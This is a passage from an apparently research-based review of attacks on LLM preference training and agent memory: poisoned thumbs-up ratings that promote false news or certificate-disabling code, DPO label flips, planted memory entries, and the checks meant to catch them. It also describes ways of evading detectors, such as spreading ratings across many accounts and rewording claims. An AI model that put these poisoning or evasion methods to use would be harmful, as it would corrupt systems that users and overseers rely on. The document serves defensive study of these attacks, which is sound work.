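A likely reason is that the attacker's prompt already contains the false sentence, so the model gets a thumbs-up for copying it. A multiple-choice question also includes that sentence as an option, while an open question requires the model to recall the claim without help. The multiple-choice test may also have been too easy because the setup lists one file of invented facts for both training and evaluation. The model may sometimes have chosen a sentence because it was familiar.

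Hillel and colleagues conclude that preference tuning can change a model's factual knowledge, and their test with false answers in the training data supports that. For an attacker who has only ratings, the results support only the narrower conclusion that the model became more likely to accept a claim once someone had presented it. That could still do harm in a system that retrieves text. The altered model might be more likely to accept the same claim from a web page or memory entry, though nobody has tested this combination.

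### Insecure code

The result for code was stronger. Programs normally check a website's security certificate to confirm that they have reached the right site. The attacker upvoted Python code that turned this check off, which would let an impostor intercept the data. After training, the insecure setting appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended answers to coding requests.

The difference from the fictional animals makes sense because the model probably already knew the setting, which is a real part of a widely used Python library. Training only had to make the model use it more often, whereas a new fact about wags appears nowhere else in the model's training. If this explanation is right, ratings are most dangerous when they promote something a model can already do but usually avoids. This would include flattery, which a chat model can produce without learning anything new.

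However, it is only one setting in one programming language, and the change is unusually simple: a single extra instruction in a line of code. Hillel and colleagues did not test flaws that depend on how several parts of a program fit together.

### How many ratings it takes

Hillel and colleagues tested whether one attacker's ratings can affect a model when mixed with the far larger number of honest ratings that a large service collects. They used false financial news, including a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day and an emergency rise in interest rates. With about 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% before the attack.

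They argue that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of the total. If so, a provider couldn't protect itself just by collecting more honest ratings. But the 73% figure conflicts with the paper's July 2025 version, so it needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker may have to add many poisoned preferences to mislead this kind of training. The paper also notes that preferences affect a model less directly than numerical rewards do, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Nika and colleagues' analysis and the earlier finding could both be right, since changing one claim about the economy may take far fewer ratings than changing how a model behaves in general.

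A ratio of 1 to 100 also favors the attacker. If a provider trained on a million ratings, 100 poisoned ones would be 0.01% of the total, a hundredth of the share in the experiment. If the provider used only one rating in 20, chosen at random, the attacker would have to submit about 2,000 poisoned ratings to get 100 into the training set.

### A weaker effect with paired replies

Many developers use a different method, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. The attack was much less effective with DPO. The model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice tests, and the claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* describes the effects as persisting under both methods, which somewhat overstates the DPO result.

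The formula for DPO suggests a reason. For each pair, training reduces

−ln σ( β(r_w − r_l) )

where r_w is the value of r for the preferred reply and r_l is its value for the rejected one. Only the difference matters, so training can succeed without making the preferred reply more common. Suppose the false reply starts with a probability of 10% and the true reply with 20%. If training lowers them to 8% and 4%, with other replies taking up the rest, the false reply has gone from half as likely as the true one to twice as likely. By the standard of the formula, this is a success for the attacker. But the model now gives the false reply less often than before.

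*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers the same explanation for a similar result. The experiment used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The attacker wanted the models to express a negative view of AI when the subject came up, even if nobody asked for an opinion. The models learned the preference in the training pairs, but it carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

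The attacker in this study supplied whole pairs of replies, while the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* could only rate what the model produced. The study is therefore not a replication, but it does suggest that the weak DPO result was more than an accident of one experiment, because an attacker with more control over the data had the same difficulty.

### What the experiments leave open

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the ratings attack, and nobody has published a test of it on a commercial training system. The original experiments covered two fictional animals, four false news stories and one insecure setting. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, and most of the figures come from Zephyr-7B. Hillel and colleagues reported the problem to major providers and acknowledged that some may already filter out suspicious ratings.

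Commercial training can also weigh user ratings against other signals, as in the GPT-4o update, where ratings contributed to one reward signal alongside others for correctness and safety. A few hundred unusual ratings would have to shift that signal noticeably and then outweigh the rest. Accidental bias can affect training more easily because a great many users like agreeable answers, so their ratings shift the signal in roughly the same direction.

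An attacker might have more success if the same feedback also determined whether a new version was kept. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines this for agents that improve through changes to written instructions, called skills, while their weights stay fixed. One model revises a skill after comparing the agent's answers with reference answers, and the system adopts the revision if it scores better on separate validation questions. The attacker corrupts some of the reference answers, which gives more control than rating answers with a thumbs-up button.

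In one test, 10 of the 100 references in each of the training and validation sets were poisoned. The revised skill scored 77 on validation and replaced a version that scored 70. It gave the attacker's answer to all 10 poisoned questions and answered 67 of the 90 clean ones correctly. If all 70 of the old version's points came from clean questions, the system replaced it with a skill that was slightly worse at the real task.

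OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, though no attacker was involved. It used thumbs-up ratings to judge a model that had been trained on them. The poisoned skill failed in a more structured task that required the agent to use tools, where the system never saved the attacker's rule.

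## What plausibility checks catch and miss

The system that adopted the poisoned skill had tested it first, but the attacker had corrupted some of the answers used in the test. Checks on memory entries can fail in the same way. A semantic plausibility check can only find conflicts between an entry and the information the software compares it with, so an entry passes if both contain the same mistake.

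Four kinds of check are common. The table applies each to the school assistant's false entry, "Boiler warranty: 5 years".

| Check | What the software does | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Puts the original question to the model several times and compares the answers | Usually before saving |
| Judge model | Has a second model accept or reject the entry | Before saving or after retrieval |
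| Other entries | Compares the entry with related ones in the store | Before saving or after retrieval |
| Cited evidence | Opens the contract and looks for the warranty's length | Before saving or after retrieval |

Checking an entry before saving it can stop an error before anything depends on it, while the original conversation is still available. Checking after retrieval adds work to each retrieval, but the check can then take into account the entry's intended use and any newer evidence.

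### Asking the same model again

A model that is guessing may give a different answer next time. Semantic entropy measures how much its answers differ in meaning. The software samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, which it can test by having a model judge whether each answer implies the other. "Five years" and "60 months" go into one group despite having no words in common. The formula is

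SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

p(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c, and the sum covers all the groups. A simple estimate of p(c) is the share of samples in group c. These sets of ten answers about the boiler are invented.

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten say five years | 0 |
| Six say five years, three say two, one says ten | 0.90 |
| Two each for five different lengths | 1.61 |

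With a limit of 0.5, the software would reject an answer from the second or third set but save the answer from the first, which is just as wrong. Many boilers have five-year warranties, so a model could easily make the same guess ten times. Semantic entropy detects guesses that vary, so it misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) and *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences for agent memory, but neither included semantic entropy. Earlier experiments suggest when it might work. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in a new session, but majority voting hardly helped in the running-sum task, where every sample relied on the same flawed history. The software should therefore leave the suspect entry, and anything based on it, out of the context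 when it samples, which is easier before the entry has been saved and reused.

The method also suits only claims that the model could have inferred from the information it had. If a user mentions a nut allergy, software could hide that message and ask the model what the user is allergic to, but the answers would vary whether or not the user has the allergy.

### Asking a second model

A different model might not repeat the first one's mistake, but what a judge model finds also depends on its instructions. In one test, *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had a model audit memories after retrieval and remove anything manipulative, toxic or logically incoherent. An entry such as "Boiler warranty: 5 years" fits none of these categories, so those instructions wouldn't call for its removal even if it were wrong.

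Wei and colleagues used the auditor against MINJA, the attack that plants false reasoning through ordinary questions. On exam questions, it reduced the attack's success rate from 66.7% to 56.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 60.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries.

A judge model did no better in a test with a newer model. Pan and colleagues manipulated the memory of an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and counted how often the agent then made the bad decision they were trying to cause. They included only questions that the agent answered correctly both without memory and with unmanipulated memory. The manipulations succeeded 58.8% of the time on average, and 57.5% with a judge model in place. A keyword filter made no difference.

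Telling the judge to look for false statements instead of suspicious ones would help with familiar subjects but not with one school's warranty, because a five-year term would probably seem reasonable to the judge too. Some accounts include plausibility in the definition of the problem. Lin and colleagues, for example, describe reasoning hallucinations as plans that seem plausible but are logically flawed or unsupported. Someone who plants a claim can also keep rewording it until it sounds ordinary.

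### Comparing entries with one another

A memory entry can look harmless until an agent uses it. Wei and colleagues give the example "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which is reasonable office advice but helps an attacker when the urgent email is a fraud. Their defence, A-MemGuard, therefore checks each entry after retrieval by examining what it would lead the agent to do.

Suppose a clinician asks for patient A's prescriptions, and the system retrieves four past records. A-MemGuard then takes these steps:

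1. For each record separately, a model works out how it would answer the clinician using that record.
2. The software reduces each answer to a short chain, such as "patient A → A's records → prescriptions".
3. A judge model reads all four chains and writes a consensus plan.
4. The judge compares each chain with the plan. If three lead to A's records and one leads to B's, it rejects the fourth, and the agent doesn't use that record.
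5. The software saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the software compares its plan with past lessons and has it reconsider if they match.

The fifth step is meant to prevent error reproduction, since the agent might otherwise save its misdirected answer as a new example.

Wei and colleagues say that this cuts attack success by more than 95%, which is true of one measure, the share of attacks in which the agent retrieved a planted record. For a medical agent, that share fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but the attacks still achieved their final goal 36% of the time in two of the four configurations, and 13% and 6% in the other two. MINJA's success rate on exam questions fell to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 23.3% with Llama, a much larger reduction than the auditor achieved.

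Retrieving more records helped the defense. In one configuration, the attack's final success rate fell from 42% to 4% when the number of records rose from two to eight. Sunil and colleagues found the opposite in an undefended agent. With a consensus check, extra genuine records can outnumber the planted ones, if most of the records are genuine.

Liu and colleagues reran the consensus check and an auditor against MINJA with newer models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first two tasks use hospital records, and the third uses general-knowledge questions.

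| Task | Model | No defence | Auditor | Consensus check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.7 | 72.7 | 14.4 |
| eICU | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-III | GPT-5.4-mini | 63.4 | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| MIMIC-III | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.8 | 0.0 | 68.6 |
| StrategyQA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6 | 20.8 | 0.0 |

The consensus check performed better in five of the six cases, even though Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence. The sixth case and the auditor's 100% on eICU suggest that either method can fail badly with a particular model and task. In tests with a different attack, both methods also gave less protection as Liu and colleagues planted more entries. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard fails once an attacker has added enough consistent forgeries to form the consensus.

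Pan and colleagues exposed a different gap. They adapted the consensus check to their benchmark and tried five ways of manipulating a memory, three of which use only genuine experiences. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Manipulation | No defence | Judge model | Consensus check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a chosen entry directly to memory | 31.7 | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| Add fabricated records to the agent's experience | 66.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 |
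| Have the agent apply a genuine lesson outside its original setting | 70.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Keep a misleading selection of genuine experiences | 68.9 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Present genuine experiences in a misleading order | 56.8 | 53.6 | 21.4 |

The consensus check worked well only against the misleading order. It had no effect on an entry written directly to memory, probably because there was no other record to compare it with.

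A check that looks for false entries could miss the cases in the third and fourth rows, because every experience behind them is true. The agent made the right decision on 96.2% of the questions used to test selection when it could learn from all the available experiences, but on only 28.8% when it learned from the misleading selection.

### Five entries from one hallucination

Other systems compare entries as they build a profile of the user. *RGMem* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that saves individual facts and summarises a topic only after at least three mentions. Once a broader category has enough evidence, a model writes a profile from the summaries and any leftover facts.

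One example uses six facts about a user's travel plans. Five are correct and concern London: a flight, a hotel search, a museum visit, a musical and afternoon tea. The model invented the sixth, a romantic weekend in Paris. The flight, hotel and museum count as three mentions of the London trip, so the system summarises them. Paris has only one mention and gets no summary. The model then looks for what the facts have in common, leaves Paris out and describes someone who plans carefully and enjoys culture.

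This worked example isn't a measurement, but it shows how aggregation can remove an isolated error from the profile. The sentence about Paris still stays in the store as raw text. Tian and colleagues describe the context in which the model answers as including up to five individual facts chosen for their match with the user's question. If the user asked about Paris, the invented weekend could be among them, even though Tian and colleagues say that an uncorroborated error can't reach that context.

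Now suppose the assistant acts on the Paris entry before anyone notices. These later entries are invented.

| Entry | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| User wants a romantic weekend in Paris | Nothing (the hallucination) |
| Sent user a list of Paris hotels | The first entry |
| Checked train times for the Paris weekend | The first entry |
| Saved restaurants near the Paris hotels | The second entry |
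| User still needs to book Paris | The first four entries |

Paris now has five mentions, as many as London. If the system counts entries about the assistant's own work, Paris passes the threshold of three and gets a summary. A consensus check would also find five matching entries that appear independent, even though four of them repeat the first.

The mathematics behind aggregation depends on this distinction. Tian and colleagues prove that the majority view of enough observations is more informative than a single observation, but the proof assumes that the observations are independent. Suppose that a claim starts with an even chance of being true, and that each witness is right 80% of the time. If five independent witnesses support the claim, the chance that it is true is

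0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 99.9%

If four of them merely copied the first, the chance is still 80%. Adding more copies never changes it.

The remedy is to count sources instead of entries. If each entry records what it was based on, the software can trace all five Paris entries to one unsupported sentence and count them once. They would then fall short of the threshold again. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) also goes beyond the content of entries, using metadata to detect groups of entries that attackers planted together. This method may work less well on the Paris entries, which an honest assistant could write over several weeks of normal use.

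### Opening the cited evidence

A check against outside evidence avoids the problem of voting, because one good document can outweigh five bad entries. GitHub (2026) describes such a check in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Copilot is GitHub's coding assistant. Its agents for writing, reviewing and debugging code share one memory for each repository (the collection of files that makes up a project).

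In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing code notices that three files contain the same version number and must change together. It saves that rule, the reason for it, and the file and line where each number appears. GitHub instructs any agent that later retrieves the memory to open those lines before relying on the rule. If the code contradicts the rule, or a line doesn't exist, the agent should save a corrected version. If everything matches and the rule is useful, it should save the rule again with a new date. Memories expire automatically after 28 days (GitHub, 2026).

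GitHub checks memories when agents read them because a rule that was true when an agent saved it may be false a week later if the code has changed. Each check involves opening a few lines, and GitHub found that this caused no significant delay.

GitHub tested the system by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, but it doesn't give the number of cases or say how often agents rejected a true memory. In other trials, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. That comparison supports giving the agent memory, but it can't show how much the checking contributed.

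The planted memories were also fairly easy to catch, since their citations didn't support them. A harder test would use memories that cite a relevant line but misstate its meaning. The lamp rule was an error of this kind, since it came from a model misreading a genuine run. A model checking the citation could misread the run again.

Code that an agent writes can also become evidence for the memory that led to it. Suppose the memory is a false rule that log file names must include the date. An agent follows the rule and creates a file with a dated name. A later agent finds that file while looking for examples and saves the rule again, now with a valid citation. GitHub doesn't report this happening. To prevent it, the software would have to distinguish code that existed before the memory from code that came after.

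In the school's case, comparing the entry with the contract would show that the entry is unsupported, but not that it is false. Kwon's recalculation of shopping bills was a narrower evidence check that compared a proposed note with the session it came from. Checks like these work best when the evidence is compact and the system has kept it.

### When a check rejects the truth

A check that catches most false entries can still reject more true entries than false ones, because most memories contain far more true entries. In a hypothetical store of 1,000 entries, 20 of them false, a check that flags 80% of false entries and 5% of true ones would reject 16 false entries and 49 true ones.

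| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| True entries | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The check catches 16 of the 20 false entries and misses four. It also flags 49 true ones. Deleting everything it flags would reduce the share of false entries from 2% to 0.4%, but would also remove about three true entries for every false one.

The balance depends heavily on how common false entries are. If 200 of the 1,000 were false, the same check would catch 160 and wrongly flag only 40. A product that stores many of its own model's guesses could therefore delete flagged entries with less risk of losing accurate ones than a product whose entries are mostly accurate.

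A check that runs when the system reads an entry can make a new mistake at every retrieval. If the check wrongly flags a true entry 5% of the time and each result is independent, the entry has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 retrievals. The real figure is probably lower, because a check will often judge the same entry the same way each time. Still, it is safer for the check to skip a doubtful entry for the current task than to delete it permanently.

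Real false-alarm rates are hard to find. Deshmukh and Das say that no existing defence has a reliable limit on false positives that holds after a change of model. Studies more often report accuracy on ordinary tasks, which can fall when a check removes useful entries. A-MemGuard lowered the medical agent's accuracy from 83.0% to 71.3% in one configuration and from 48.9% to 39.2% in another, but hardly changed it in the other two. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a method that rejects answers far from the others in meaning. None of its five settings did well on both accuracy and blocking attacks. One setting kept out every planted record but left accuracy at 38%, while another brought accuracy to 64% but let 98% of the attacks succeed.

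Plausibility checks are most likely to wrongly reject true entries that are surprising, and these can be the most useful to store. A model can guess without any memory that a boiler's warranty lasts five years, but it needs an entry to learn that this one lasts only two. A judge that relies on general knowledge may rate two years as less plausible than five. If the store already contains several entries based on the wrong length, a consensus check would reject the correct one.

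Tian and colleagues describe a similar danger when a system summarises a user's history. A user has logged dozens of strength-training sessions, then reports switching to gentle exercises after a back injury. The injury may be treated as noise in an ordinary summary, which would still describe the user as someone who lifts heavy weights. An assistant that relies on that summary could recommend exercises that make the injury worse.

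RGMem tries to prevent this by storing the usual pattern and any important exception separately. In a test on part of a benchmark about changing preferences, the system identified the user's latest preference 74.1% of the time with exceptions stored separately and 52.6% with a single summary. In the software's records, however, the injury closely resembles the invented Paris weekend, because each is one recent entry that doesn't fit the rest. If the user really had mentioned Paris, the steps that removed the hallucination could also have removed a true plan. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the pattern, such as the user's original message.

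Software can also keep a doubtful entry without trusting it fully. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, describes a memory that stores a verifier's confidence and labels with each entry after writing it, and later uses them to rank entries, merge them or retire those that conflict. Agents with this memory completed more tasks than agents with a verifier that only filtered entries once. In the boiler example, a label such as "no source found" would let the assistant keep the five-year figure as a lead and look for the warranty document before writing to the installer.

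## What audits of feedback and memory catch and miss

An audit can examine only what the software recorded when it saved an entry, and a label such as "no source found" depends on that record. If the school's assistant kept only the words "Boiler warranty: 5 years", nobody could later find out whether the figure came from the contract, the caretaker or a guess.

### What to record

These are the records an auditor would need to trace the boiler error.

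| Record | In the school's case | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The assistant | Whether the claim came from a person or a model |
| Evidence | The installer's contract, which gives no length | Whether anything supported the claim |
| Time | Two years before the pump failed | Which of two matching entries came first |
| Later uses | The letter and the second entry | What else needs correcting |

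Auditors need similar records for each rating: the account, the time, the full prompt, the reply, the model version and the training runs that used the rating. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, an auditor who sees only the false reply and the thumbs-up could take the rating for an honest mistake, but the full prompt makes the method obvious because it asks the model to choose at random.

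*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that stores four details with each memory: the agent that wrote it, the interface it came through, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and a dated list of changes. An operator can use these to isolate everything one agent wrote. The details would identify the assistant as the author of the boiler entry, but they don't include the evidence for the entry, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the assistant had guessed it or read it.

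Provenance is most useful when it separates what a user said from what a model inferred. Suppose a caretaker says "I'm not in on Friday" and the assistant saves "Caretaker doesn't work Fridays". If the entry is labeled "inferred" and links to his words, a later reader can see that he may have meant only one Friday. If he then confirms that he never works Fridays, the software should add his confirmation as a new record and leave the old label unchanged.

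*MemLineage* (2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each entry and keeps the signatures in a log designed to expose tampering. This can show which component wrote an entry and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the entry is true.

### Quarantine and rollback

Lineage is a record of which entries led to which others. In the school's store, it would link the first boiler entry to the letter, and the letter to the second entry. When the installer disputes the claim, the operator can quarantine all three, meaning the software stops using them while somebody checks them. The operator can then restore any that have independent support.

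Rollback restores the whole store to an earlier saved state. It needs no lineage, but it also removes everything the system learned afterwards. If the store has gained 500 entries since the boiler error and two of them are wrong, a rollback also deletes the 498 good ones. It suits errors that somebody notices within hours. Neither method can recall a letter that the school has already posted.

Lineage is hard to record accurately because a model may read dozens of entries and use only one. *MemLineage* uses an algorithm to estimate how much each entry contributed, instead of treating everything the model read as a parent. If an estimate is too low, removing a bad entry would leave its descendants in place, like the rules derived from the lamp rule.

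The most direct test of cleaning up a poisoned store comes from *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations. The test planted 30 harmful entries of five kinds and compared seven clean-up procedures, using this score:

score = 2EU / (E + U) × R

E measures how thoroughly the procedure removed the planted entries, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well it prevented the planted material from coming back. A procedure scores zero if it does nothing, because E is zero, or if it wipes the store, because U is zero.

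Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, with a score of 0.64, and worked on four of the five kinds. The fifth was a harmful instruction inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic procedure except wiping the store removed any of these, so the recovery tool sets them aside for a person to review.

The boiler entry would also have survived, because it came from the school's own assistant. To catch it this way, the system would have to treat a model's unsupported inferences as untrusted, even when the model belongs to the operator.

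Confirming that a deletion worked is hard too. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier research that calls verified forgetting an open problem.

### Finding 100 bad ratings among 10,000

Ratings are harder to audit than memories because there are so many of them and each contains so little. Suppose an attacker adds 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 clean ones, and a reviewer reads 100 of the total at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned rating is about

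1 − (10,000 / 10,100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance depends heavily on the size of the sample and the size of the service.

| Clean ratings | Poisoned ratings | Ratings reviewed | Chance of at least one in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 1% |

A reviewer who sees a poisoned rating must still recognise it. A thumbs-up on a false report about share prices looks normal to anyone who doesn't check the report. If the reviewer recognises half of the poisoned ratings they see, the chance of catching at least one falls from 63% to about 39%. Catching one also doesn't reveal the other 99.

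Grouping ratings works better if the attacker is careless. Software can group them by the claim in each reply, so that all 100 ratings for a 9% fall in the S&P 500 appear together and the reviewer has only one fact to check. It can also group them by account and show that one user praised the same claim 100 times. An attacker can respond by using 100 accounts and wording the claim 100 different ways. Software that compares meanings may still group the reworded claims, but the attacker's ratings are harder to separate from honest ones if many other people are discussing the same subject.

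Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured how much it matters whether an attacker reuses accounts. Their method first looks for ratings whose overall distribution is abnormal, without knowing who gave them, and then adds up the evidence against each account. They kept the manipulated events the same but assigned them to fewer and fewer accounts.

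The result is an AUC score, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen manipulating account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen comparison account. It rose from 0.500, no better than chance, to 0.797 as the attacker reused accounts more. The method is therefore poor at detecting an attacker who uses a new account for every few ratings, even if the ratings are visibly distorted.

Checks on votes have a similar limit on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people rank AI models by voting on pairs of answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that simple attacks leave repeated voting patterns that a site can detect, but that using several accounts weakens checks on individual users. Filtering out suspicious votes reduced the effect, but the strongest attacks still raised a model by more than six places.

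Other signals include the age of an account, the device behind it and bursts of ratings. AATMF's *Feedback Loop Manipulation*, a practitioner's checklist, also suggests slipping in comparisons with known answers and watching for raters who gradually become more lenient. These ideas are sensible, but the checklist gives no evidence of how well they work.

### Limiting what one person can change

A developer can also limit the damage without identifying the attacker. The simplest way is to cap how many ratings from one account enter training. Another is to estimate each rater's preferences and use the median.

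Suppose five raters value frankness at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The mean is 3.2 and the median is 3. If one of the raters who chose 4 reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 22.4, while the median stays at 3.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to training. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Ordinary training on human ratings lacks this property, according to research that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites, because one rater can steer the result. With the median method, the most a dishonest rater can gain is roughly proportional to

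κ √(d / n)

Here n is the amount of rating data, d is the number of features used to describe a reply, and κ depends on how well the rater's own data covers the possible replies. More data shrinks the advantage of lying. But the guarantee covers only one rater acting alone, not one person with 100 accounts. It also depends on having enough ratings from each person to estimate their preferences, and many chatbot users probably give only a few.

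Some systems require agreement between people who usually disagree, which should make it harder for one faction to take over. X and Meta use this approach to decide which user-written fact-checks to show. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that coordinated users could fake this agreement. Using historical data, they calculated that fewer than 10 ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality fact-checks over the threshold for consensus. In some cases, a "Not Helpful" rating even raised a fact-check's score. They examined only the core scoring method, without the companies' added protections against abuse, so the real systems may be harder to manipulate.

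### Training with and without a batch

A suspicious batch matters only if it changes the model, and the most direct way to check is to train one version with the batch and one without it, then ask both the same questions. If only the first version's answers present a 9% fall in the S&P 500 as fact, the batch is the likely cause, though the developer should repeat the training to rule out chance differences.

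Test questions have to cover the manipulated claim. The poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments barely changed scores on general tests, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it approved the GPT-4o update. Grouping ratings by claim can help, since any claim that attracts an unusual cluster of ratings can become a test question. The developer should ask about the claim in both multiple-choice and open questions, because the attack had much more effect on multiple-choice answers.

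Training a large model again for every batch is expensive. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated the effect of each rating without retraining. Their formula is

I(d) = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

The term ∇ℓ(d) describes how the model's error on rating d changes as the model's weights change. ∇L(V) describes the same change for error on V, a small set of trusted examples, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how the weights interact in training. If I(d) is positive, counting rating d more heavily in training would make the model do worse on the trusted examples.

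They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons between pairs of replies. In one test they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer replies, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The method's AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on statistical outliers or uncertain predictions.

The method also found mistakes in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Checking the most suspicious labels first would save a reviewer a lot of time, but 38 of them were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting all 100 would remove many honest judgements.

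Min and colleagues got good results with as few as 50 trusted examples, but the examples have to suit the problem. They used concise answers to find a bias towards length and less flattering answers to find sycophancy. When the trusted examples came from a different collection, the AUC fell to 0.620. A set with no questions about share prices would probably not help much in finding poisoned financial news. The biases in these tests also followed a fixed pattern, but a real attacker could adapt to the detector.

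### Training safely on bad ratings

Developers can also assume that some labels are false and train the model so that those labels do less harm. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) covers the case where an attacker can swap the preferred and rejected replies in up to K pairs. The developer doesn't know which pairs the attacker chose and has no clean data, but does know an upper limit for K.

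In the simple models they study, swapping a pair changes its push on the model by a fixed amount:

s = β‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ measures how much the two replies differ in their numerical features, and β is a training setting. The developer can calculate s for every pair before training. The defence removes the K pairs with the highest s, whether or not anyone tampered with them.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues swapped 30% of 160,000 pairs and measured how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker swapped the highest-impact pairs, the defence reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. That attack suits the defence very well because both select pairs by the same score.

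The defence helped much less against an attacker who chose pairs to steer the model towards a particular target. Keeping the model close to its starting point gave a distance of 0.1296 on its own and 0.1176 when combined with the defence, a reduction of 9.3%.

Many attacks also succeed with a swap rate far below 30%. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which attackers succeeded by adding 0.5% poisoned preferences or swapping 0.3% of labels. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the defence helped when attackers swapped 20% to 30% of the labels. Against smaller attacks, it could do more harm than it prevented, because it also discards honest ratings. If the developer sets K too low, the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply.

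The guarantee also covers only simple models that score replies by adding up features, though Yang and colleagues ran some early tests on small models of another kind. Two replies that differ only in whether they say "five years" or "two years" would probably have similar features, so the defence would tend to keep that pair even if its label were false.

Screening for unusual data is unreliable. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that, in tests on image generators, statistical detection could do worse than chance, flagging poisoned pairs less often than clean ones.

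### Following errors through a recommender

Recommendation systems have the same problem as chatbots when they learn from choices that they influenced. In *EchoTrace* (earlier called "Echoes in the Loop"), Park, Lee and Lee (2026) audited such systems at three stages instead of only checking the final recommendations. They used real records of people's choices of films, books and local businesses, but simulated what happened next. The main simulation ran for five rounds. In each round, it treated every recommended item as one the user chose, added it to the user's history and retrained the system.

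| Stage | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing user profiles | Does the inferred occupation match the real one? | Wrong for 93% of film users |
| Writing user profiles | Does a second run infer the same occupation? | Different for 15% of film users |
| Recommending | Does the item exist in the catalogue? | 4% of films, 7% of books and 13% of businesses didn't |
| Learning from recommendations | Which past item does the model give most attention? | An item the system had added, for 86–92% of users |

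The system saved its guesses about users' jobs in their profiles, which is a problem because a model can't be expected to infer someone's job from the films they watch. It called many people film critics, although that occupation wasn't in the data. Comparing the first two rows also shows that asking the same model again is a weak check, because at least three-quarters of the users got a false occupation that stayed the same on the second run.

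Errors from the first stage persisted, and more than 93% of the inferred occupations were still wrong after repeated rounds. In the last stage, the system's own past recommendations usually received the most attention, which is the weight a model gives to each part of its context. This suggests a feedback loop but doesn't prove one, because a model can attend to an item without that item changing its recommendation.

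When real choices made up half of the new history, the share of users whose most-attended item came from the system fell to 45–65%. The system also recommended more of the films that people went on to choose, a measure of accuracy that rose by 24% over the five rounds. An audit that tracked only accuracy would have made the system look healthy, even though the most-attended item in about half the users' histories was still one of the system's own recommendations.

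Park and colleagues used different systems for different stages. One wrote false profiles and another invented films, so the results show where to look for errors but don't trace a single error from start to finish. The recommending model, OPT-6.7B, is also old and small, and newer models may invent fewer items. Park and colleagues leave remedies to future research.

### OWASP's recommendations and the evidence

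OWASP's threat guide recommends many of these measures for preventing memory poisoning and cascading hallucinations. The guide doesn't say how well each one works, but other research gives some indication.

| OWASP's recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
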